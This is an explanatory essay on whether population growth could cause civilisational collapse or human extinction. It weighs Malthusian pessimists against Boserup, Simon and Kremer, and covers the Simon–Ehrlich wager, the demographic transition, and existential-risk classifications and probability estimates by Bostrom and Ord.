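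*The Limits to Growth* has a better record than its reputation suggests. It calculated that the oil reserves known in 1972 would last 20 years if consumption kept growing. Critics often describe this as a prediction that oil would run out by 1992, but the book expected further discoveries and also gave a figure of 50 years for reserves five times as large. Oil had still not run out when those 50 years ended in 2022.

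Michael Kelly, an engineer at Cambridge, made the general objection to the Ehrlichs in the same journal. In *Why a collapse of global civilization will be avoided*, Kelly (2013) lists warnings by Malthus about food, the economist William Stanley Jevons about coal and more recent authors about oil, and argues that ingenuity overcame each danger just as people were predicting disaster. He faults the Ehrlichs for leaving out the progress already under way. This criticism is fair, but Kelly is also extrapolating, because people may not always invent a solution in time even though pessimists have underestimated invention in the past.

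In their reply, *Future collapse* (2013), the Ehrlichs asked whether they or Malthus had really been wrong about food. They noted that some 850 million people were seriously undernourished, when only about a billion people had been alive in Malthus's day. An obituary, *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* (2026), defends him similarly, citing the growing number of people exposed to hunger as the world's population quadrupled in his lifetime. But 850 million was 12% of the population in 2013, and in Malthus's time most people were poor enough to go hungry in a bad year. Undernourishment on that scale is a disaster, but it is different from hundreds of millions of people starving to death. The Ehrlichs also conceded that the food produced in 2013 could have nourished everyone if people had shared it equitably, so hunger that year was not a sign that humanity had passed the limit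 of what the Earth could grow.

In his 1968 forecast, Ehrlich said that no programme begun by then could avert the famines, so the forecast cannot be defended as a warning that helped to prevent them. False alarms of this kind can also do harm. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, published on the website of the geographer Danny Dorling, argues that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies.

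### Whether the crash is only late

The more serious defence is that fossil fuels have only postponed the crash. Population Connection, which Ehrlich co-founded in 1968 as Zero Population Growth (Nater 2026), credits him in its June 2026 magazine with the remark that humanity had not solved its population problem but financed it with "a credit card issued by the atmosphere" (Population Connection 2026). On this account, the harvests that refuted him in the 1970s could not last, and a damaged climate, empty aquifers and thinner soils will bring the crash he predicted.

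Collapse could have been delayed rather than avoided. Farmers did raise yields with fossil fuel and groundwater, and carbon dioxide emitted in the 1970s is still warming the planet. But if the collapse can always come later, no decade without one counts against the prediction. Testing it requires either a date or a measure of the accumulated depletion and damage.

The standard run shows industrial output per person falling from about 2015, but by United Nations figures, manufacturing output per person was about 16% higher in 2023 than in 2015. Nebel and colleagues' recalibrated model puts the downturn later, in the 2020s and early 2030s. If industrial output and food per person are both still rising in the late 2030s, that version will also have failed, and a second postponement would deserve little trust.

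Life expectancy is a better test of the theory than population size, because World3's population falls because deaths rise, and a real population may also shrink because people have fewer children. It is also a better measure than the crude death rate, which can rise merely because a population ages. Covid-19 lowered life expectancy in 2020 and 2021, but it has since recovered. A lasting worldwide decline that began with shrinking food and medical supplies would be strong evidence for the theory.

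Humanity's ecological overshoot can also be measured. If, over several decades, carbon emissions fell towards zero, water tables stopped sinking and soils stopped thinning while harvests per person held up, humanity would have ended its overshoot without a crash. The Ehrlichs accept part of this test, since they write that they would be more optimistic if climate scientists turned out to be wrong.

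Rees argues that renewable energy cannot replace fossil fuels in time, and cites figures according to which wind and solar power met only about 2.3% of final energy demand. But he also argues that success would be worse than failure, because cheap clean energy would let people keep depleting the planet's other resources. A rapid spread of solar power would therefore disprove his first argument but not his forecast of collapse. To test the second argument, one would have to check whether a world with plentiful clean energy used up its forests, fish, soils and minerals faster.

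### Coming down to four billion by choice

Some people who accept that humanity is in overshoot think its population can still shrink without a crash. In 2026, Mark Keegan and an international team published "Achieve Sustainability by Easing Population to 4 Billion by 2200" in *Sustainable Development*. Their target is close to the population in World3's standard run in 2100, but they would reach it a century later and through fewer births instead of more deaths. Keegan (2026), in *Gently easing population to 4 billion by 2200*, proposes lowering the total fertility rate to 1.75 by 2050 without coercion and keeping it there.

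The arithmetic is roughly right. If women have 1.75 children on average, when 2.1 would keep the population level, each generation is about five sixths the size of the one before. Over five generations of thirty years each, a population of 9 or 10 billion would fall by about 60%, to about four billion.

One of the co-authors, the philosopher Philip Cafaro, explains the reasoning in *Cutting the global population in half to achieve sustainability*. Environmental impact equals the number of people multiplied by the impact per person, so the main driver of an increase is whichever of the two grew more. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 15 billion tonnes in 1970 to 35 billion in 2020, a factor of 2.3. Population rose by a factor of 2.1 and emissions per person by only 1.1. Cafaro reports that population was the main driver for five of the eight impacts the team studied: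 wildlife decline, carbon emissions, energy use, freshwater use and ecological footprint, a measure of the demand on nature. For mineral extraction and pesticides, population and use per person mattered about equally, and for plastics, use per person mattered more. *A world of 4 billion?* (Nater, 2026), which summarises the same paper for Population Connection, lists six impacts driven mainly by population because it includes pesticides.

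However, multiplying world population by average emissions per person overstates how much population growth contributed to emissions, because it treats each additional person as an average emitter. Most population growth since 1970 took place in countries where people emit little, and much of the rise in emissions came from people growing richer.

Nater gives population figures for the three futures the team compared. The last of these figures comes from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle.

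| Scenario | 2100 | 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| UN high fertility | 11.4 billion | 21.2 billion |
| UN low fertility | 9.0 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Fastest progress in schooling and contraception | 6.9 billion | 4.1 billion |

The figures for 2200 are very uncertain. Recent UN projections stop at 2100, and Nater notes that the 21.2 billion comes from a 2004 publication. The projected impacts are even less certain. Cafaro writes that the team held impacts per person steady. If so, every impact in 2200 would be 6.6 times as large at 21.2 billion people as at 3.2 billion, but he reports three times as much freshwater use and thirteen times as much pesticide. Those ratios better fit Nater's description, which is that the team extended the curves linking each impact to population between 1970 and 2020. Those curves cover populations from about 3.7 to 7.8 billion, so they are a weak basis for projecting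 impacts at 21 billion.

Keegan's team would reach four billion through girls' schooling, access to contraception and freedom to use it. Nater adds that 259 million women who want to avoid pregnancy are not using modern contraception. Three years before the paper appeared, the economic historian Timothy Guinnane asked in *Can the world sustain a population of more than 4 billion people?* (2023) whether any policies that people would defend could bring the number down so far. He also pointed out that a long, slow decline was coming anyway. Wider access to contraception is easy to defend, but it cannot guarantee any particular total, since couples who are free to choose may not average 1.75 children.

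The pessimists also disagree about whether four billion would be few enough. The estimate by Bradshaw and colleagues that Cribb cites is 2.5 billion, and Rees (2023), in a second paper from that year, proposes about two billion. Cafaro treats four billion as an interim target and would leave the final number to later generations. He also writes that billions of individual choices are already moving the world slowly towards population decline. Anyone who accepts this has to argue that collapse will come because the population, at today's eight billion or the expected peak of ten billion, stays too large for too long, rather than because growth never stops.

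## The case that growth checks itself

Many economists and demographers expect neither collapse nor extinction. They think Malthus underestimated how much people would change their farming methods and family size. Growing populations find ways to produce more food from the same land, which raises its carrying capacity, and people have fewer children as they become healthier and better off, which eventually ends the growth.

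### How crowding changes farming

Malthus thought the food supply determined how many people could live. The Danish economist Ester Boserup, in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), argued that population also determines how people farm. Where land is plentiful, farmers clear a patch of forest, sow it for a year or two and leave it for at least 20 to 25 years while the trees grow back. As their numbers rise and forest becomes scarce, they return to each plot sooner, at first after six to ten years and later after one or two. Eventually they plant every year, and in the most crowded regions at least twice a year. A plot that gives two harvests in 22 years under the first system gives 44 with two crops a year.

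Farmers switch to intensive methods only when population pressure makes the extra work worthwhile. These methods require weeding, manuring and irrigation, and each hour of labour produces less food. Boserup's argument therefore explains how a growing population can avoid famine, but not how it can become richer.

Boserup also rejected the idea that people in the tropics left land fallow because the soil was too poor for anything else. In parts of Nigeria, farmers were growing crops intensively on the same type of soil that others left fallow for decades. She suggested that fertile soil may be a result of intensive farming rather than its cause. If so, estimates of carrying capacity based on present farming methods will be too low.

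But people do not always make the change in time. Boserup accepted that some populations had ruined their land, and mentioned the bare hills in old centres of civilisation from China to the Mediterranean. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization warns that shortening the fallow works only up to a point, after which the soil degrades and yields fall unless farmers move to permanent cultivation. A World Bank study of six African countries found that farmers had responded to rising populations by cropping their land more often, but with less irrigation, fertiliser and investment than Boserup's theory suggests. In three of the six, too few households used chemical fertiliser to replace the nutrients their crops removed. Those farmers were harvesting more by running down the soil, so they were overshooting the land's carrying capacity rather than raising it.

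### People as the ultimate resource

The economist Julian Simon extended this kind of argument from farmland to everything people use. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981, enlarged 1996), he argued that shortages lead to their own solutions. More people with higher incomes want more of a material, so its price rises. The high price rewards anyone who finds a new source, a way to use less or a substitute. Most of those who try fail, but a few succeed, and their knowledge remains available to everyone. The price ends up lower than it was before the shortage. Simon's examples include the move from wood to coal, oil and nuclear power.

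Simon granted that additional people are a burden at first, since children need food and schooling for years before they produce anything. He also thought the process worked well only where people were free to trade and keep what they earned. But he saw no limit to the process in the long run. In *Resources and Population*, a 1996 article for physicists, he wrote that one acre of hydroponic farm under artificial light could feed a thousand people, and that builders could stack such farms a hundred storeys high.

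Those farms would save land but use a great deal of energy. A person's food supplies about 120 watts. Even if the plants stored 2% of the lamps' electricity in their edible parts, growing that food would take 6,000 watts, more than twice what the average person now uses for all purposes. A growing population that relied on artificial light would therefore reach the waste-heat limit sooner. Simon's claim of "no limits" is a poor answer to the arithmetic of endless doubling, but it could still be right about the next few centuries.

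Simon also argued that people must create more than they use up, since otherwise the species would have perished long ago. This shows only that they have done so until now. He conceded that no scientific test could settle whether it is better to think of the world's resources as a closed stock or as an open system that knowledge keeps enlarging.

### Kremer's model of population and technology

The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), turned Simon's idea into a model and looked for evidence in all of human history. Following Malthus, he assumed that population grows until income per person falls to a fixed level at which births just match deaths. He also assumed, following Simon, that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Since everyone can use an invention once it exists,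 technology improves at a rate proportional to the total population.

Suppose that p people work a fixed amount of land with technology A and produce Apᵅ, where α is less than 1 because each additional worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is then Apᵅ⁻¹. If population always adjusts to keep this income constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With g standing for each person's inventiveness, technology grows at the rate gp, so

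(1/p) dp/dt = gp/(1 − α), or dp/dt = [g/(1 − α)]p².

This is von Foerster's doomsday equation with k equal to 1, so growth is again faster than exponential. Kremer reached it from economic assumptions instead of by fitting a curve.

The historical record follows the model fairly well until the 1960s. By Kremer's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. Across the record, the annual growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. The early population figures are rough, but Kremer found the same pattern in three other sets of estimates.

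Population and technology could also grow together because better technology feeds more people. Kremer used a natural experiment to test whether larger populations invent more. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small nearby Flinders Island. If all five regions began with similar technology and about the same number of people per square kilometre, the largest region had the most potential inventors and should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus sailed.

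| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | less than 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer found that larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Mainland Australia came next, with hunter-gatherers who used boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five regions, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with size, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

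Five regions are still a very small sample, and they differed in more than their number of inventors. A large landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which would give its people an advantage even if they were no more inventive. When Kremer set the model to match the density of the Old World, it predicted about 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate of the real density. The experiment supports a link between population size and technology, but it can't show how strong the link is.

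Kremer also worked out a version of his model in which population takes time to respond to income, which avoids the doomsday equation's infinite population. In this version, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise. He assumes that people have fewer children at high incomes, so population growth then slows because of prosperity rather than hunger. He warned that the model leaves out exhaustible resources and any final limit to technology, either of which could mean that population growth makes people poorer in the long run.

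### The Green Revolution

Between 1961 and 2021, the world's average cereal yield rose from about 1.35 tonnes per hectare to about 4.15, according to United Nations figures. The area planted with cereals grew by only about 14%, but the harvest grew to 3.5 times its original size. Population grew to 2.6 times its original size, so there was about a third more grain per person.

Much of the gain in poorer countries came from the Green Revolution, the spread of new wheat and rice varieties from the 1960s. Traditional wheat grows tall with plenty of fertiliser, then falls over under the weight of its grain. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, crossed it with a Japanese dwarf variety to produce short, stiff plants that could hold up a heavier crop. Breeders in the Philippines did the same for rice. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million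 in 1970, during which time Ehrlich doubted that the country could ever feed itself.

The Green Revolution shows that people can raise food production faster than population for decades, which Malthus thought impossible. It gives less support to Simon's account, in which high prices attract the inventors, because governments and charitable foundations paid for most of the research out of fear of famine. Borlaug did not think that invention would be enough. He said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the new crops had won "a breathing space" of perhaps three decades, and that the world also had to bring down its birth rate.

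### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In a 1980 *Science* article, *Resources, Population, Environment*, Simon dismissed many warnings about population growth as "false bad news". He then challenged pessimists to name any raw material they expected to become scarcer and to bet on its price. Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at September 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. The population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

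Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, worked out who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 periods, and the 1980s were among his fifteen worst. Their data end near the top of a commodity price boom, which somewhat favours Ehrlich. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) scores each metal separately in each decade since 1900 and finds a roughly even split between the two men.

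Prices over a single decade depend heavily on recessions, wars and speculation, so the long run is a fairer test, and there the evidence favours Simon. According to Our World in Data, the prices of the five metals are not much different from those in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that only copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, though the tungsten figures stop in 2019. If these metals were running out, their prices should have risen by now. But flat prices do not support Simon's stronger claim that natural resources become less scarce with every decade. As evidence for it, he could cite Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse's 1963 book *Scarcity and Growth*, which showed, according to the Hoover Institution, that 11 of 13 minerals became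 cheaper between 1870 and 1956. He could also cite wages, which have risen so much that an hour's work now buys far more copper than in 1900.

Metals are an easy case for Simon's theory, because mines have owners who charge for what they extract. Most farmers who pump groundwater pay for the pump and its power but not for the water, so they don't face a rising water price as the aquifer empties. The same problem arises wherever people can release carbon dioxide into the atmosphere for free. *Julian Simon, Optimist and Critic of Env. Pessimism*, a set of college teaching notes, lists as one worry whether his reasoning applies to the Earth's limited capacity to absorb waste. Substitutes can appear in such cases too, as they did for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but it took an international treaty to make companies switch.

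Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered to bet on fifteen trends, including higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air and less farmland per person. Simon refused because he would bet only on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Neither bet could have settled the argument, because a society in overshoot can prosper for a time, so each man could have won the bet he preferred.

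### The demographic transition

Invention raises the number of people the Earth can support, but it can't do so for ever, so the argument that growth checks itself also depends on births falling. They fall as part of the demographic transition, whose stages follow a regular order. The rates in this table are round numbers for an imaginary country.

| Stage | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Yearly growth |
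|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | 40 | 38 | 0.2% |
| Deaths have fallen | 40 | 18 | 2.2% |
| Births are falling | 25 | 10 | 1.5% |
| After the transition | 11 | 10 | 0.1% |

At first many children are born and many die, so the population hardly grows. Then cleaner water, better food and vaccines reduce deaths, especially among young children. Parents go on having as many babies as before, but far more of them grow up, so the population grows quickly. After some decades couples begin to have fewer children. Growth slows gradually as the large generations already born pass childbearing age. In the end births and deaths are both low and roughly equal, and the population is much larger than at the start.

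In Sweden, which has unusually old population records, the death rate began its lasting decline in the early nineteenth century, but the birth rate did not do so until near the century's end. The population grew by about 1% a year for most of that time. Poorer countries began this change later, when they could import vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides. Their death rates fell within decades and their populations grew by 2% or 3% a year, which is why world growth did not peak, at about 2%, until the 1960s. Their birth rates often fell faster too. Britain took about 95 years to go from more than six children per woman to fewer than three, while Iran took about ten.

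The world's total fertility rate fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, according to World Bank figures cited in Dougan's *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (2026). The 2023 rate was 4.7 in low-income countries, 2.6 in lower-middle-income countries and about 1.5 in richer ones. Africa's rate has fallen from almost 7 in the 1970s to almost 4 now, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024).

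This slowdown came entirely from a fall in the birth rate, which was much larger than the fall in the death rate. The world's death rate fell from about 13 per thousand in 1968 to about 8 today, which on its own would have raised annual population growth by half a percentage point. Average life expectancy rose by more than fifteen years over the same period. Malthus had allowed for late marriage as a preventive check, but he expected prosperity to lead people to have more children until the larger population had used up the gains. Since the 1960s, people in countries that became more prosperous have nearly always had fewer children.

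### Why families became smaller

Researchers disagree about what brought births down. Many economists emphasise income. Raising children takes time, and parents with higher wages give up more pay for each hour they spend at home. Kremer cites studies finding that population growth rose with income for most of history, when people were poor, but that fertility has fallen as incomes have risen in recent times. But income can't be the whole explanation. India's total fertility rate is already about 2.0, well below the average for countries at its income level. French families began to shrink in the eighteenth century, long before families in Britain, which was richer.

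Better child survival must have contributed to the fall, since parents who expect to lose children need more births to reach the family size they want. In the early 1960s nearly one child in five died before the age of five, so 5.3 births left a woman with about 4.2 surviving children. Today fewer than one in 25 dies, and 4.4 births would leave just as many. Better survival therefore directly accounts for about 0.9 of the 3.1-birth fall. It may explain somewhat more, because parents who fear losing a child may have extra children as insurance. Most of the fall still came from people wanting, or at least having, smaller families.

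Schooling lowers birth rates in several ways. Children at school cost money and earn nothing, and girls who stay there longer tend to marry later and can get better-paid work. Nigeria introduced free primary schooling in 1976, and some regions and age groups gained much more from it than others. Una Osili and Bridget Long used these differences to separate the effect of schooling from that of family background. They found that each additional year of school reduced the average number of children a woman had by age 25 by about 0.25.

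The importance of contraception is more disputed. From 1977, health workers in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, took contraceptives to women's homes in about half of the villages. Women there had about 15% fewer children than women in the other villages, but births fell steeply in both groups. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that women's wishes affect fertility more than contraceptives do, because the number of children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries. But knowing that they can limit births may itself make people want smaller families.

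Changing norms could explain why births sometimes fell where incomes and schooling had changed little. A large study of Europe's provinces, led by the demographer Ansley Coale at Princeton, found that births tended to start falling at about the same time in neighbouring provinces that shared a language, even when one was much poorer. In Brazil, births fell in areas that had begun to receive a television network known for its soap operas, in which most of the heroines had one child or none.

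Governments also used force. China's fertility rate fell from about 6 births per woman in 1970 to less than 3 by 1979, under a campaign that pressed couples to marry late and have few children, and the harsher one-child policy followed in 1980. Coercion can't explain the similar falls in Thailand, Brazil or Iran, but it means the fall in the world's birth rate was not entirely voluntary.

These causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A girl who stays at school is also likely to earn more, lose fewer children and know more about contraception. Which cause matters most will affect whether low birth rates last. But none of the causes requires hunger or a rising death rate, so a population can stop growing long before it runs out of food.

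### What invention still has to do

Falling births make the optimists' case much easier to defend, because invention no longer has to keep up with a population that keeps doubling. If the population peaks at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, as the UN expects, farmers will need to feed 24% more people than today. If diets and the amount of farmland stay the same, cereal yields would have to rise by about one tonne per hectare in almost sixty years, compared with the 2.8 tonnes per hectare they gained in the sixty years after 1961.

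Even this slower progress isn't guaranteed. As people become richer they eat more meat, which increases demand for grain, and a hotter climate will reduce yields in many regions. Further gains also require more and more research. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists reported that American crop yields had kept rising fairly steadily since about 1970, but that sustaining this growth had taken several times as much research. In Kremer's model a growing population supplies the additional researchers. Once the population stops growing, they will have to come from better schooling or from a larger share of people working in research.

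Pessimists also object that the Green Revolution used up stocks of fossil fuel and groundwater instead of permanently raising the capacity to grow food, and they are partly right. While cereal yields tripled, the world's use of nitrogen fertiliser, which is still made with gas and coal, rose about tenfold. In the Indian state of Punjab, where the new crops did much to end the country's dependence on imported grain, farmers pump out more than one and a half times as much groundwater each year as flows back.

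The dwarf plants are a lasting gain. They put more of their growth into grain and less into straw, and farmers can keep sowing them after the gas runs out. Fertiliser can last too if factories stop making it from fossil fuels. Punjab's groundwater is a harder problem, because better seed and cleaner fertiliser do not refill an aquifer. Farmers there could waste less water or replace rice with crops that need less of it. If they do neither, their harvests will shrink when the wells fail, even if India's population has stopped growing by then.

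## How existential-risk researchers classify population pressure

Most existential-risk researchers discuss population growth under headings such as resource depletion, climate change and war, or call it a risk factor, rather than treating it as a way humanity could end. How they classify it depends partly on evidence about the Earth and partly on how each defines an existential catastrophe.

### Crunches and permanent stagnation

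The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the first widely used classification in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. An existential risk would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. He calls a danger "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it, however terrible it would be, and he includes moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity in this category.

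Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds, then renamed and redefined them in a second paper in 2013. The old and new kinds match only roughly.

| 2002 name | 2013 name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Intelligent life from Earth dies out (in the 2002 version, fairly suddenly) |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | People live on but never reach a much higher level of technology |
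| Shriek | Flawed realisation | People reach that level, but only a sliver of what would be desirable comes of it |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination | An advanced civilisation arises and later loses what made it valuable |

Population growth appears on none of Bostrom's 2002 lists, but resource depletion and ecological destruction are his first example of a crunch. "The natural resources needed to sustain a high-tech civilization are being used up," he writes. In his scenario, some other cataclysm destroys modern technology, and survivors could struggle to rebuild it because the most accessible coal and oil and the best ores are already gone. He adds that surviving records of old technology could make rebuilding easier. In this scenario, population growth would make rebuilding harder by depleting those resources faster, but it would not cause the collapse.

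Bostrom lists runaway global warming last among eleven bangs, which he orders roughly from most to least probable. He leaves out biodiversity loss and air pollution because he thinks they are too unlikely to wipe out humanity. His omissions also include a gradual loss of human fertility, so he considers a shortage of births but not an excess. He thinks crunches in general are much less probable than bangs, but would reconsider them if technological and economic progress slowed substantially.

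Goff (2025) explains that in the 2013 version, permanent stagnation means that civilisation lasts a long time but its technology stays far below what is possible. This can happen in three ways. In an unrecovered collapse, people survive but don't rebuild. In a recurrent collapse, they rebuild and collapse again, as a society might if it overshot its resources each time it recovered. In a plateau, progress stops without a collapse. Bostrom measures all three against "technological maturity", which is close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is physically achievable.

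### Sorting by what fails

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, also covers less extreme disasters. In the introduction, they suggest that ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage would be enough to make a disaster a global catastrophe. The famines Ehrlich predicted would have exceeded that death toll many times over. The book has chapters on supervolcanoes, comets, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence and totalitarian government, but none on population growth.

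In the same year, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a survey of experts who had attended a conference on these risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The experts also gave separate estimates for eight dangers, all of them wars, weapons, diseases or new technologies, so the survey doesn't show how they would have rated hunger, ecological damage or population growth.

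In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge instead classify threats by which critical system they would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. The critical systems include the planet's physical and chemical cycles, ecosystems, the human body, technology and institutions, and a single threat can damage several of them.

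Population pressure fits this scheme. In Punjab, for example, groundwater is sinking as farmers pump more water to grow grain for a larger population. The damage begins in the water cycle and moves to the food supply. Prevention fails because nobody charges farmers for the water. The global spread is harder to explain, since an empty aquifer in India does not empty the aquifers of Brazil. Higher grain prices could spread the harm through world trade, or hunger could start a war. Anyone who thinks population growth could end humanity has to explain how such harm would reach everyone.

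Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) distinguish hazards from vulnerabilities (weaknesses that let a hazard do harm) and exposures (the points of contact between the two). They suggest that vulnerabilities and exposures may contribute most to the collapse of a complex system such as civilisation. In this scheme, population growth is barely a hazard itself, but it increases exposure when more people settle on flood plains, and vulnerability when more of them depend on the same few grain exporters.

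### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) goes further than these classifications by giving each danger a probability. Ord discusses overpopulation mainly as an old fear. He recalls Ehrlich's forecasts of mass famine, attributes their failure largely to the Green Revolution, and points out that population growth has slowed. He then considers shortages of fossil fuels, phosphorus, topsoil, fresh water and metals, and finds no evidence that any of them would threaten humanity's long-term potential. According to a study he cites, even losing all pollinators, including honeybees, would reduce the world's crops by only 3 to 8%.

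Ord still estimates a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that environmental damage will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Much of his concern is about unforeseen harm. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *The Precipice* includes most of his other estimates for comparison.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
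| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, and population growth is only one cause of environmental damage, so his figure for extinction through overpopulation would have to be smaller. Ord offers these numbers only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a reader more sceptical about unprecedented events might put the total risk at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 6.

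In a later update, Ord explains why he has become less worried about climate change. Governments and companies have reduced the danger by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Scientists have also found that a given amount of carbon dioxide is less likely to cause extreme warming than they feared, so the danger was always smaller than it seemed. The fear of overpopulation has weakened for the same two kinds of reason. People had fewer children, and farmland could produce much larger harvests than Ehrlich expected.

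### What a risk factor adds

Ord's estimates for individual dangers leave out the harm that risk factors do by making other dangers worse. He measures a risk factor by asking how much safer humanity would be without it. In symbols, the contribution of a factor f is

Pr(X | f as it is now) − Pr(X | f at its lowest),

where X is an existential catastrophe within the century and Pr is its probability. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, he applies this to war between great powers. If someone could press a button and rule out such wars for a century, he thinks the total risk would fall by about a tenth. A tenth of 1 in 6 is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is nearly seventeen times his figure for nuclear war as a direct cause. Countries at peace would cooperate better against every other danger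 and build fewer weapons.

Ord's very rough guess is that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to total existential risk. He has in mind mostly the strain it puts on governments, which have limited attention and goodwill for shared problems. The contributions of different factors can add up to more than the total risk, because one catastrophe may require several factors, and removing any one of them would prevent it.

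Population pressure could add more to the risk of extinction by making other dangers more likely than by ending humanity on its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that population pressure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity by itself this century, and that all other dangers together have a 10% chance. If population pressure makes those other dangers a tenth more likely, their combined chance rises to 11%. The indirect effect is then one percentage point, compared with a hundredth of a point for the direct effect.

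| Invented effect of population pressure | Change in the risk | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ends humanity by itself | 0 to 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Makes a 10% risk a tenth larger | 10% to 11% | 1 |
| Makes a 10% risk a hundredth larger | 10% to 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Doubles a risk of 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Doubles a risk of 1 in a million | 0.0001% to 0.0002% | 0.0001 |

Raising a large risk slightly can therefore add more danger than raising a small risk by a large proportion, so overpopulation could matter even if it is very unlikely to kill everyone directly. But the one percentage point in this example comes entirely from the assumption that population pressure makes other dangers a tenth more likely. If it made them only a thousandth more likely, the added risk would still equal its direct risk, and nobody could detect so small an effect in historical data.

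Population is also harder to fit into Ord's formula than war, because a world without great-power war is easy to imagine but the lowest possible population is zero. The comparison needs a different baseline, such as 8.3 billion people with no further growth or the four billion that Keegan's team proposes, and each would give a different answer. It is also uncertain whether a larger population raises or lowers the risk. If Simon and Kremer are right that more people produce more inventions, a smaller population might be slower to develop a vaccine or a substitute for a scarce metal. Ord argued in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* (2014) that debates about population tend to overlook the benefits of additional people, including the value of their own lives.

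### Why some groups put population near the top

ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review in *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction* examines what could kill everyone and how likely that is. He accepts that pollution, resource depletion, soil erosion and deforestation could make civilisation considerably less resilient, but he finds a direct link from them to extinction implausible. He also cites Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, who think civilisation would survive barring something as unlikely as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. In his only sentence on population, he writes that people have feared for half a century that its growth might lead to collapse, but that research increasingly suggests it will peak and begin to fall this century.

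William Rees and Cribb think that eight billion people are already too many, so a peak in population doesn't address their concern. ÓhÉigeartaigh's finding on resource depletion and soil erosion is a stronger reply to them because it holds whether or not the population is growing.

Campaigners and some scientists, including the Commission for the Human Future, rank population much higher. In *Too many people*, Cribb cites a 2025 warning from research institutes in Potsdam and Stockholm that humanity has exceeded seven of nine "planetary boundaries", the limits within which they think the Earth's systems stay stable. He sees overpopulation as the common thread in such warnings, and defines it to include consumption as well as numbers. Population Connection's *Population and Natural Resources* says that since the 1970s humanity's demand on nature has exceeded what the planet can regenerate,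 and is now about 1.7 times that amount. It blames growth in both population and consumption.

Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Cribb and Population Connection ask what drives environmental damage, and population is an obvious answer because more people use more of almost everything. ÓhÉigeartaigh asks what could kill the last survivors, and a condition that contributes to nine problems out of ten may still be unlikely to do that. The figure of 1.7 is evidence of overshoot if the method behind it is sound, but it can't be used to compare overshoot with nuclear war.

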